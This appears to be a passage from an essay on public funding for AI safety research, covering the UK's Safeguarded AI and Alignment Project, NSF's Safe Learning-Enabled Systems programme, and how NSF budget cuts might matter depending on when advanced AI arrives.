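Several governments now fund foundational research with safety as its stated aim, which none of the confirmed funders of RLHF's early components did. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on guaranteed safe AI that Dalrymple created. The programme aims to let engineers quantify the safety of an AI system in a particular use. Its status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

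The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable partners. It offers grants and computing power to researchers from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science to work on alignment. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI among the new contributors, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. The program allows for the possibility that advanced AI may come soon by paying people to apply subjects they already know. The results of those projects are unconfirmed.

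In the United States, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. The money was for research on ways to keep learning systems safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen, including methods of inspecting a model's internal logic for faults that ordinary testing would miss. Whether NSF has funded another round is unconfirmed.

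These sums are small compared with general science budgets, which pay for most of the research that might prove unexpectedly important. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57%, to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion in January 2026, about 3% less than the year before. NSF also cancelled more than a thousand existing grants in 2025. Its final budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, is unconfirmed.

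Martin Hellman, who shared a Turing Award for public-key cryptography, warns in the Communications of the ACM special issue that the cuts to universities will harm the economy and national security. For AI safety, the damage would depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, losing a new mathematics grant will hardly affect the methods available by then, though cancelling an existing grant could still remove a researcher who was ready to help. If it arrives in 2040, the students whom universities could not afford to admit in 2026 would have been mid-career by then.
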